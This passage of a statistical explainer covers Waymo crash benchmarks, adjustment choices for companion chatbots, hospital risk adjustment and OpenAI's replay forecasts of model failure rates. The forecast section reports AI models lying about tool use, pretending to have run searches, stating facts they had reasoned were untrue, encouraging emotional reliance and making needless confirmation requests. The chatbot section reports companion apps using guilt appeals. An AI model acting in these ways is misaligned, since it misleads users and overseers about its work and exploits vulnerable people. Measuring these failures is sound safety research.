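The adjustment sometimes counts against Waymo. The company's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the multiplier there was below 1. Comparison with an unadjusted county average would have made Waymo look too safe at first, and not safe enough once the service reached the busy northeast of the city. The multiplier corrects for the difficulty of the streets, regardless of whether the company should get credit or blame for choosing them.

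Adjusting for time of day was harder because the federal traffic figures are annual averages, so for San Francisco, Chen and colleagues used a local traffic study from 2016. Waymo did 40.5% of its driving between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. The effect of adjusting for time of day alone ranged from lowering the benchmark by 2% to raising it by 16%, depending on crash severity.

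In 2026, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used detailed traffic data from the company Inrix to adjust the human benchmark for place, hour and day of the week together. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, they found that people driving where and when Waymo does would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate, depending on the outcome. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's rate was 82% below this benchmark for injury crashes, 86% below for airbag crashes and 90% below for serious or fatal injuries. Without the adjustment, the injury figure would still be between 69% and 75%. The adjustment is too small to account for Waymo's lower crash rate, though it could change whether a system about as safe as people appears safer or less safe than them.

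Overnight driving makes up 1.5% of human mileage and four times that share of Waymo's, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*. People crash at roughly two to six times their average rate between midnight and 4 am. If the overnight crash rate is four times the average, increasing the overnight share of miles from 1.5% to 6% would raise the benchmark by about 14%, so much of the total adjustment must come from location and other hours.

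Waymo also reports that it had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected over the 127 million miles, and that 189 (53%) of those avoided crashes would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. That share depends on how much Waymo drives in those hours and how often human drivers crash then, so it does not show that Waymo drives better at night than during the day.

### Results through June 2026

Waymo's safety page now covers 271.3 million driverless miles. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer), 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed (357 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer). These figures are adjusted for location but not for time of day. The 95% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected, so allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

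The injury results vary a good deal between cities:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 |
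| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, because its human benchmark is high. Without San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 73%. The city's human drivers have 3.4 times Phoenix's rate of injury crashes but only 1.5 times its rate of airbag crashes. More collisions with pedestrians and cyclists could explain this gap, or differences in how police record minor injuries. The airbag ratios for the three largest markets are closer together than the injury ratios, at 0.16 in San Francisco and 0.23 in both Phoenix and Los Angeles.

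As with chat assistants, these ratios cannot be used to rank companies with different mixes of driving. A company that ran an exact copy of Waymo's system only in San Francisco would score 0.10, and one that ran it only in Los Angeles would score 0.35.

### Unreported crashes, empty cars and bad weather

Robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report theirs to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its human injury benchmark by nearly half. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes relative to the benchmark would be 74%. The national estimate may not fit every city. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites a San Francisco study in which police records lacked 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants. Waymo's advantage does not depend on the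 correction, because its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82% without one.

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate because they have no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes across several companies involved an empty vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury (44% when the car had passengers), compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. If all Waymo's crashes injured people as often as the crashes with passengers did, its 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 72%. This estimate is rough because the study included only 167 driverless crashes and trips with passengers may follow different routes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag comparison avoids this problem.

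The researchers cannot adjust the human benchmark for weather because nobody has data on how many miles people drive in different conditions. The benchmark includes crashes in all weather, while Waymo suspends driving in the heaviest fog, rain and blowing sand. Such conditions are fairly rare in Waymo's current cities, but this mismatch could matter more in places with hard winters.

The age of the cars matters less than it did for Tesla. Waymo's safety page describes an insurance study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

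### Too few miles to judge fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles. The *Stoplights* study calculated how many freeway miles a driverless fleet would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between its fatal crash rate and that of human drivers. A fleet with 75% fewer fatal crashes would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles, depending on the city, and one with 25% fewer would need 8.4 to 21.4 billion. Surface streets have more fatal crashes per mile, so a fleet would need fewer miles there.

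A fleet's record in minor crashes may not predict its record in fatal ones. On the freeways in the same study, rear-end crashes made up about half of police-reported crashes but 9% to 23% of fatal ones, while crashes involving pedestrians or a single vehicle made up a larger share of fatal crashes. Waymo's pattern is encouraging because its injury crashes are down more for pedestrians (93%) and single vehicles (97%) than for rear-end collisions (48%). The result for head-on collisions is less clear, with nine airbag crashes compared with 13 expected.

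Even if Waymo had driven enough miles, the comparison would need local benchmarks. According to Waymo, the fatal crash rate for human drivers on surface streets is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston.

### The average driver or a sober one

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The company defends including them because it wants to measure how its cars change the status quo. Critics, including Streetsblog USA in *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), consider that standard too easy.

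Goodall estimated in 2021 that "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Compared with such drivers, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. Adding the earlier correction for empty cars would lower it to about 58%, which would still leave Waymo well ahead. The 58% figure is only a rough sensitivity test because the two corrections come from different sets of crashes.

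The choice of which human drivers to compare with Waymo matters more once the benchmark is adjusted for the hour. Human crash rates are high after midnight partly because more people drive drunk. The adjusted benchmark therefore includes more drunk driving, which makes Waymo look safer by comparison. Goodall's two-thirds is an average over all hours, so it probably understates how much safer sober drivers are late at night. The right comparison for a particular ride depends on what the passenger would have done otherwise. Someone leaving a bar might have driven home drunk, in which case the average late-night crash rate understates the risk of the alternative. If the same person would have called an Uber, the right comparison is a professional driver who is probably sober.

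*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, had a much higher one. But the human rate may be too low, because ride-hailing companies have no standard rules for reporting minor crashes.

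Waymo uses a stricter comparison in some of its testing. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes simulations that compare the system with a "nominal safe driver". Later work models an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. A simulation can assume that the driver is attentive throughout, but to calculate a comparable crash rate on real roads, researchers would need to know how many miles attentive people drive, which nobody records.

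### Independent assessments

Waymo employees wrote the benchmark studies, and the company has an interest in the result. It has reduced the scope for bias by publishing the crash identifiers, the mileage and the human data for each cell, so that outsiders can redo the calculation. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has published or accepted several of the studies.

Waymo still chooses which results to feature. In September 2025, it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its safety page, though they remain in the downloads (Waymo, 2025). Jang cites an earlier comparison in which Waymo's rate was 55% below the human rate for police-reported crashes and 80% below for injury crashes, so Waymo dropped a less flattering measure. Its stated reason is sound, however, because California's records omit many crashes that cause only property damage, which makes human drivers there look safer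 than they are.

The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes involving driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, even though the researchers did not reweight by cell or hour.

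The city results agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in reportable crashes at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, with a 4% increase in Austin based on a small sample. California's missing crashes cannot explain the gap between San Francisco and Los Angeles. It may arise partly because Teoh and colleagues used the human crash rate for the whole urban area. Raising that rate by the 38% that Chen and colleagues found for San Francisco would change the city's reduction from 35% to 53%.

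Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 of the more serious recent crashes, and its title also suggests that human drivers often run into Waymos. Waymo's benchmark ignores fault, so these crashes still count against it.

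Independent researchers still depend on the company for much of their evidence, because operators write the crash descriptions and supply the mileage. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against the coded fields in the same federal reports. The fields indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions. Of the crashes that caused an injury, 7.5% looked too minor to report because the description didn't mention the injury.

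These weaknesses call for outside audits. But they could erase the main result, an 82% reduction in injury crashes, only if Waymo were overstating its mileage more than fivefold or reporting fewer than one in five of its injury crashes.

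## What should not be adjusted away: minors and distressed users of companion chatbots

Waymo's benchmark corrects for the streets its cars drive on, regardless of who chose them. This is harder to defend for *companion chatbots*, which developers design to engage people emotionally, often in the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their users include many minors and many lonely or distressed people. Adjusting a chatbot's harm rate for its mix of users would remove the part that comes from having more of these users, but the developer may have attracted them on purpose or made them more distressed. *Over-adjustment* means removing a difference that the developer caused and should answer for.

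### What companion developers decided

Users of Character.AI, for example, create the characters they talk to, which range from video-game heroes to imitations of Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company markets the product as "AI that feels alive". Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says users could get round the minimum age of 16 by entering a false date of birth.

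Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company marketed its product as safe for young users and hosted characters modelled on Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street. The state also alleges that chatbots labelled as psychologists or doctors gave minors mental health advice.

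Other design choices affect how long people stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps answered users' goodbyes with guilt appeals or similar tactics, which significantly increased engagement. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends letting users control what a companion remembers and take their data elsewhere, because corporate control of that memory can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence.

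Lawsuits changed some of these choices. In October 2024, a family filed a wrongful death suit over their son, Sewell Setzer, and Character.AI limited sexual dialogue with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day, then to less in later weeks, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also introduced age checks.

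New rules and more lawsuits followed. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million Italian fine for the companion app Replika, and companion-chatbot laws in California, New York and Connecticut. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, and 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children in any sale of the business (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI the same month (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

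### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether to adjust for a characteristic depends on its causal role. A *confounder* is a characteristic users already have that affects both which product they use and how much harm follows. A *mediator* is an effect of the product's design that in turn affects harm. A *collider* is affected by both the product and the harm.

```
Confounder:   product  ←  user's age           →  harm
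Mediator:     product  →  long conversations   →  harm
Collider:     product  →  user files a report  ←  harm
```

Adjusting for a confounder makes a comparison fairer, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companion apps have the same kinds of users. Both give 10 harmful replies per 100,000 turns in the first hour of a conversation and 200 after that. One app lets conversations run on, so 20% of its turns come after the first hour. The other cuts them short with a time limit, so only 2% do. The crude rates are 48 and 13.8 per 100,000 turns. Stratifying by whether a turn comes before or after the first hour makes the apps look identical, which hides the benefit of the time limit.

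Adjusting for a collider can create a difference where none exists. In another invented example, two apps each give harmful replies in 1% of conversations. One has a prominent report button, and its users report half of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. The other hides the button in a menu, and its users report 20% of the harmful conversations and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

| Share of conversations with harmful replies | Prominent button | Hidden button |
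|---|---|---|
| Reported conversations | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| Unreported conversations | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| All conversations | 1% | 1% |

The two apps are equally harmful, but the one with the hidden button looks worse in both strata. The pooled comparison is the right one here, unlike in the opening section's examples of Simpson's paradox. An auditor who studied only reported conversations would also wrongly conclude that the app with the hidden button is more harmful.

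### Which characteristics to adjust for

| Characteristic | Source | Adjust? |
|---|---|---|
| Age, language, prior illness | The user | Usually |
| Distress on arrival | The user | Usually |
| Personas, memory, default settings, refusal policy, session limits | The developer | No |
| Distress that grows during long conversations | Disputed | Not in the main comparison |
| User reports and complaints | The product and the harm together | No |

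Default settings and refusal policy are part of the product. If one assistant refuses more requests for self-harm methods than another, comparing them only on the requests they answered would hide a reason the first is safer.

Whether to adjust for age depends on the question. A user's age is fixed, but an app's marketing and characters can change how many of its users are minors. A parent choosing an app for a 14-year-old wants to know how each app treats 14-year-olds, so the comparison should adjust for differences in the apps' age mix. A regulator asking how much harm a company caused by attracting minors also needs the unadjusted total.

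The recorded age can also depend on the product. Character.AI's in-house tool analyses users' chats, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*, so its accuracy may depend on how much people reveal to their companions. Minors who pass as adults appear in the data as adults, so the adjustment makes no allowance for their real age. That seems fair when the developer is responsible for keeping minors out.

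Distress is harder to classify because some of it exists before people use the product, and the product may add more. *I am here for you* (2025) found that a relational style of conversation appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Design can therefore raise the share of distressed users without making anyone more distressed.

It is unclear whether companion chatbots make people more distressed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. The link with heavy use could arise because lonely people talk to companions more. A randomized trial avoids that problem, and *Hyper Attachment* describes one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The word games were more habit-forming.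 But a trial of that size could easily miss serious harm to a small minority.

Companions may also reduce distress. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, also cited in *Hyper Attachment*, 30 volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Adjusting for users' distress later in a conversation would hide such a benefit as well as any harm.

Hospital statisticians have a rule for this problem. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) advised Medicare to base expected deaths only on the patient's condition on arrival. Their example is cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. It strongly predicts death, but poor care can cause it, so adjusting for shock that develops after admission would give the hospital a "pass". They describe a similar rule in employment discrimination cases, where expert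 witnesses usually have to leave job rank out of their models because the employer decides who gets promoted.

An auditor of chatbots could likewise adjust for distress in a new user's first messages and count any later increase as a possible effect of the product. The auditor would sometimes blame the product unfairly, because a person in trouble may make small talk for an hour before mentioning it. The method would also work only for new accounts, because someone starting a fiftieth conversation with a companion that remembers the earlier ones may already have been affected by it.

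### Splitting a difference into mix and behaviour

In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two crude rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates within strata. For products A and B, with shares w and failure rates r in each stratum:

R(B) − R(A) = Σ (w(B) − w(A)) × (r(A) + r(B)) ÷ 2 + Σ (r(B) − r(A)) × (w(A) + w(B)) ÷ 2

The first sum is the contribution of mix: the difference in shares, multiplied by the average of the two failure rates. The second is the contribution of behaviour: the difference in failure rates, multiplied by the average share. In the opening section's invented example, assistant A had 19.9 harmful replies per 100,000 turns and assistant B had 47.6. The difference of 27.7 splits as follows:

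| | Mix | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turns | −0.04 × 9 = −0.4 | −2 × 0.97 = −1.9 |
| Distress-related turns | +0.04 × 900 = +36.0 | −200 × 0.03 = −6.0 |
| Total | +35.6 | −7.9 |

B's larger share of distress-related turns adds 35.6 to its rate relative to A's, and its better replies subtract 7.9. These figures follow the convention of averaging the results from A's and B's failure rates. Valuing the difference in mix at A's failure rates alone would give +39.6 for mix and −11.9 for behaviour, and using B's alone would give +31.7 and −4.0, so the signs are the same each time.

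The arithmetic does not determine who is responsible for the 35.6. B's developer would deserve no blame for the mix if doctors recommended B to patients in crisis, but it would be responsible for much of the 35.6 if it advertised to lonely teenagers or if B's long conversations made people distressed. Even a partial contribution from B's design could outweigh the benefit of its better replies. Each extra percentage point of distress-related turns adds about 8.9 to B's rate, so this happens if the design accounts for more than 0.9 percentage points of the four-point difference.

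### The dispute over small hospitals

American hospital regulators have argued for years about which differences a hospital should be held responsible for. One dispute concerns *volume*, the number of patients a hospital treats for a given condition. In 2006, half of US hospitals treated no more than 15 Medicare patients for heart attacks. A hospital with two patients can only have a death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so Medicare's model pulled the estimates for small hospitals towards the national average.

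Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) checked the model on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. It significantly underestimated deaths at small-volume hospitals, and adding volume to the model improved its predictions. Some of the same researchers extended this work in George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*. At low-volume hospitals, 28.3% of patients died within 30 days, but a model like Medicare's predicted 23.1%. Among similar patients at high-volume hospitals, 19.8% died. The Medicare-style model classed all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. A model that included volume, staffing and other hospital characteristics classed 906 of them as having high mortality.

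The argument against using volume is that it can be unfair to a good small hospital, which has too few patients to outweigh the poor record of other small hospitals. Volume can also result from quality, since patients may avoid a bad hospital. Ash and colleagues neither endorsed nor rejected using volume to estimate a hospital's own death rate, but they insisted on leaving it out of expected deaths. Otherwise, a ratio of 1 for a small hospital would mean only that it was typical of small hospitals.

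The same distinction would help an auditor who has only a few conversations from a new companion app. The auditor can use data from other companion apps to improve the estimate of the new app's harm rate, but should not use it to set the standard the app has to meet. If companion apps are compared only with one another, a fault they all share will not count against any of them.

### The dispute over poor patients

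Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted more often than expected. The expected number did not originally account for poverty. Supporters of adjustment argued that poor patients return more often for reasons outside a hospital's control, such as unstable housing, and that the penalties took money from the hospitals that treated them. Without adjustment, a hospital could also improve its score by avoiding poor patients. Opponents replied that adjustment would hide worse care for the poor, weaken the incentive to improve it and suggest that poor patients were entitled to less. The National Academies' *Accounting for Social Risk Factors in Medicare Payment* (2017) treats the harms raised on both sides as real risks.

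In 2017 the National Quality Forum, which evaluates US health care measures, advised keeping social risk factors out of most readmission measures (Ready 2017, *NQF*). Congress had already ordered a compromise. Since fiscal year 2019, Medicare has compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes (CMS, *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*).

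*Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries* cites findings that the change saved some hospitals as much as $436,000 a year, and that 14% of hospitals in the fifth with the most Medicaid-eligible patients no longer paid a penalty. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS* reports that in fiscal 2026 the average penalty was 0.33% for hospitals with the highest share of these patients and 0.35% for those with the lowest. Comparing hospitals within groups tends to even out the penalties between groups whether or not care is equal, so the similar averages are not evidence that poor patients now get equally good care.

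The National Academies recommend a more careful adjustment, based on how much worse poor patients do than other patients *at the same hospital*. Differences between hospitals are an unreliable measure of the effect of poverty because poor patients may be concentrated in worse hospitals.

In a hypothetical example, companion apps E and F have equal traffic, and minors on both get harmful replies twice as often as adults do.

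| | App E | App F | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per 100,000 turns with adults | 10 | 30 | 16.2 |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 turns with minors | 20 | 60 | 54.3 |
| Share of turns with minors | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Crude rate | 11 | 48 | 29.5 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, using pooled rates | 0.55 | 1.23 | 1 |

App F is three times as harmful as app E to both minors and adults, but its age-adjusted ratio is only 2.2 times E's. Most of the minors use F, so rates pooled across the apps make minors appear to face 3.4 times the risk adults do, and the adjustment allows too much for F's young users. Within each app, minors face twice the risk adults do, and adjusting by that difference would restore the correct factor of three.

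Even the twofold difference could be the developers' fault if both had neglected minors, and no adjusted score can show that. The National Academies therefore conclude that monitoring disparities requires publishing separate results for disadvantaged patients. For companion chatbots, that would mean publishing one harm rate for minors and another for users who arrive in distress.

### Publishing several versions

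When people disagree about what to adjust for, a developer can publish the results with different sets of adjustments. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose that 5% of B's turns are distress-related, with 3% coming from users who arrived distressed and 2% from users who became distressed while talking to B. All of A's distress-related turns come from users who arrived distressed. Suppose also that every turn by a user who arrives distressed is distress-related, and that the standard mix has 2% distress.

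| Harmful replies per 100,000 turns | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 19.9 | 47.6 |
| Adjusted for distress on arrival | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Adjusted for all distress | 29.8 | 23.8 |

B is better only in the last row, where it is not held responsible for the distress that developed during its conversations. The middle row is the best main comparison if distress on arrival can be measured well. It still leaves out any harm B's developer caused by attracting distressed users, so the unadjusted rate should appear beside it.

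Hospital studies suggest that adjusted and unadjusted results often agree, but small changes can matter a good deal to hospitals near a cut-off. *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment* compared 23 hospitals with and without adjustment for these factors. Five changed category for 30-day readmissions, and none did for 7-day readmissions. In *Evaluation of Changes in Veterans Affairs Medical Centers' Mortality Rates*, adjusting for socioeconomic factors barely changed death rates from heart failure and pneumonia, yet about 12% of hospitals moved to a different fifth of the ranking.

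Publishing several versions also lets each developer advertise the most flattering one. B's developer would choose the last row and A's would choose the first. A regulator could choose the main version in advance, as with the standard mix, and require developers to show the others whenever they quote it.

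## OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates from replayed conversations

The adjustments described so far start with a sample that has the wrong mix of uses and correct it afterwards. A developer with its own logs can often skip the correction by drawing conversations at random from the target population. Each kind of use then appears about as often as in real traffic, and every case can be weighted equally. OpenAI uses this idea to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT.

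The method, *deployment simulation*, uses an unreleased model to replay old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on the "Thinking" models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which reason at length before they reply. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, half of the forecast failure rates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the rates OpenAI later observed. But the failure rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, were about as close to those observed rates as the forecasts were.

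### From an old conversation to a new failure rate

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the unreleased model, X, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
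4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of failure, have another AI model grade the replies, and count the failures.
5. After the release, grade X's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the failure rate when X answers prefixes from Y's traffic, and r(X) for the rate once people are using X. With w for the shares of traffic in each stratum and rₛ(X) for X's failure rate there:

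r(X → Y) = Σ wₛ(Y) × rₛ(X)

r(X) = Σ wₛ(X) × rₛ(X)

The first line is direct standardization, with Y's traffic as the standard mix. A random sample of that traffic contains each stratum in roughly its actual proportion, so nobody has to define the strata or measure their shares. The forecast is right if the traffic stays the same and X behaves in the replay as it does in use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, and traffic from the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. The results therefore cover only part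 of OpenAI's traffic, and replaying more of the same logs would not show how the missing users differ.

### Multiplying test failures by traffic volume

One way to forecast failures with fewer resources is to measure a failure rate on test prompts and multiply it by the expected traffic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) does this with 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at the least random setting. The expected number of failures is Q × p, where Q is the number of queries and p is the share that fail.

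By this formula, Google's small open model Gemma 3N would give 5,361 harmful replies per 100,000 queries, about 4 times the 1,262 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The gap depends on what counts as a failure. If replies that fail to refuse also count, the figures are 19,504 and 1,715, a ratio of about 11. If incoherent replies count as well, Gemma's figure stays the same and GPT-OSS-20B's rises to 7,821, which lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

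Like other test scores, these figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. If one query in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest were harmless, Gemma's 5,361 harmful replies would fall to about five. Repeating each prompt 100 times gives a precise failure rate for those 90 prompts but doesn't measure how often people send similar ones. Broadwater calls the formula a first-order approximation and warns that repeated replies may not be independent, but the mix of prompts is probably the larger problem.

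A test score can be a very poor guide to a failure rate, as OpenAI's *challenging prompts* show. These are real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report both figures for GPT-5.4, and the last column below gives their ratio.

| Type of failure | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
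| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The figures in the second column are not a constant multiple of those in the first. Sexual content was the most common of these failures in use, even though GPT-5.4 failed the harassment prompts three times as often as the sexual content prompts.

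For a fairer comparison, the researchers converted the test scores to forecast rates separately for each type of failure. They fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate for the three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had a perfect test score, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The observed rate was 11.4, and the replay forecast was 12.0.

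### What the forecasts got right

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which failures will become more common. The researchers compared replay with the challenging prompts on nine types of disallowed content over three releases, 27 changes in all. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

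Much of that advantage comes from extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts could only predict no change, and they missed all three large changes. Without extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the prompts on 7, and over changes of any size replay was right on 17 of 24 and the prompts on 16. Replay's success on extremism still counts in its favour, because test suites often become too easy for newer models. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay got all four large changes right and the prompts got two, but over all nine types each method was right seven times.

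Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives some of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
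| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The most accurate forecast was for lying about tools, such as inventing the output of a search. GPT-5.4 did this three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. The least accurate was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. It predicted a slight decrease from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate more than doubled.

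The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, so a developer that used these forecasts to approve a release would have expected the model to be safer than it was.

The observed rates are useful apart from the forecasts because they include the kind of absolute figures that OpenAI's October 2025 post on distressed users left out. Per 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm, 5.2 that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs, and 32.1 that encouraged emotional reliance. The last figure is about as high as the share of all messages in which OpenAI had earlier found signs of attachment, 0.03% or 30 per 100,000. The definitions and the traffic probably differ, since otherwise almost every such message would have to have received a bad reply.

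### The harder comparison

Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates run from about one to several hundred per 100,000, any forecast that predicts invented facts to be common and extremism to be rare will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 when using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast.

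The researchers had anticipated this problem and registered a test of whether replay beats the assumption that nothing changes. For a forecast p, with K failures observed in N turns, the loss is:

L(p) = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

The loss is larger when the forecast gave the observed count a lower probability. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 types of failure, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test recalculates the average difference with every possible combination of signs for the 20 types' differences, and counts how often the result favours replay at least as strongly as the actual average. This happened in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the study found no overall gain from replaying the conversations.

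A few common failures dominate this average. Replay lost heavily on untrue facts, gained almost as much on lying about tools, and lost about half as much on calculator hacking. Leaving out untrue facts alone would make the average favour replay. Twenty types of failure and one release are therefore too few to show a general advantage for replay, but the result does not show that replay is useless.

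Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better on the failure types that mattered, those whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of these 11 types, compared with three of the other nine. But this split favours replay, because assuming no change must give a bad forecast whenever the rate changes a lot. A developer also cannot know before the release which rates will change. The eight successes are still some evidence for replay, since its forecasts could have missed those changes too, but they have to be weighed against its false alarms and missed risks elsewhere.

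### Corrections after the outcomes were known

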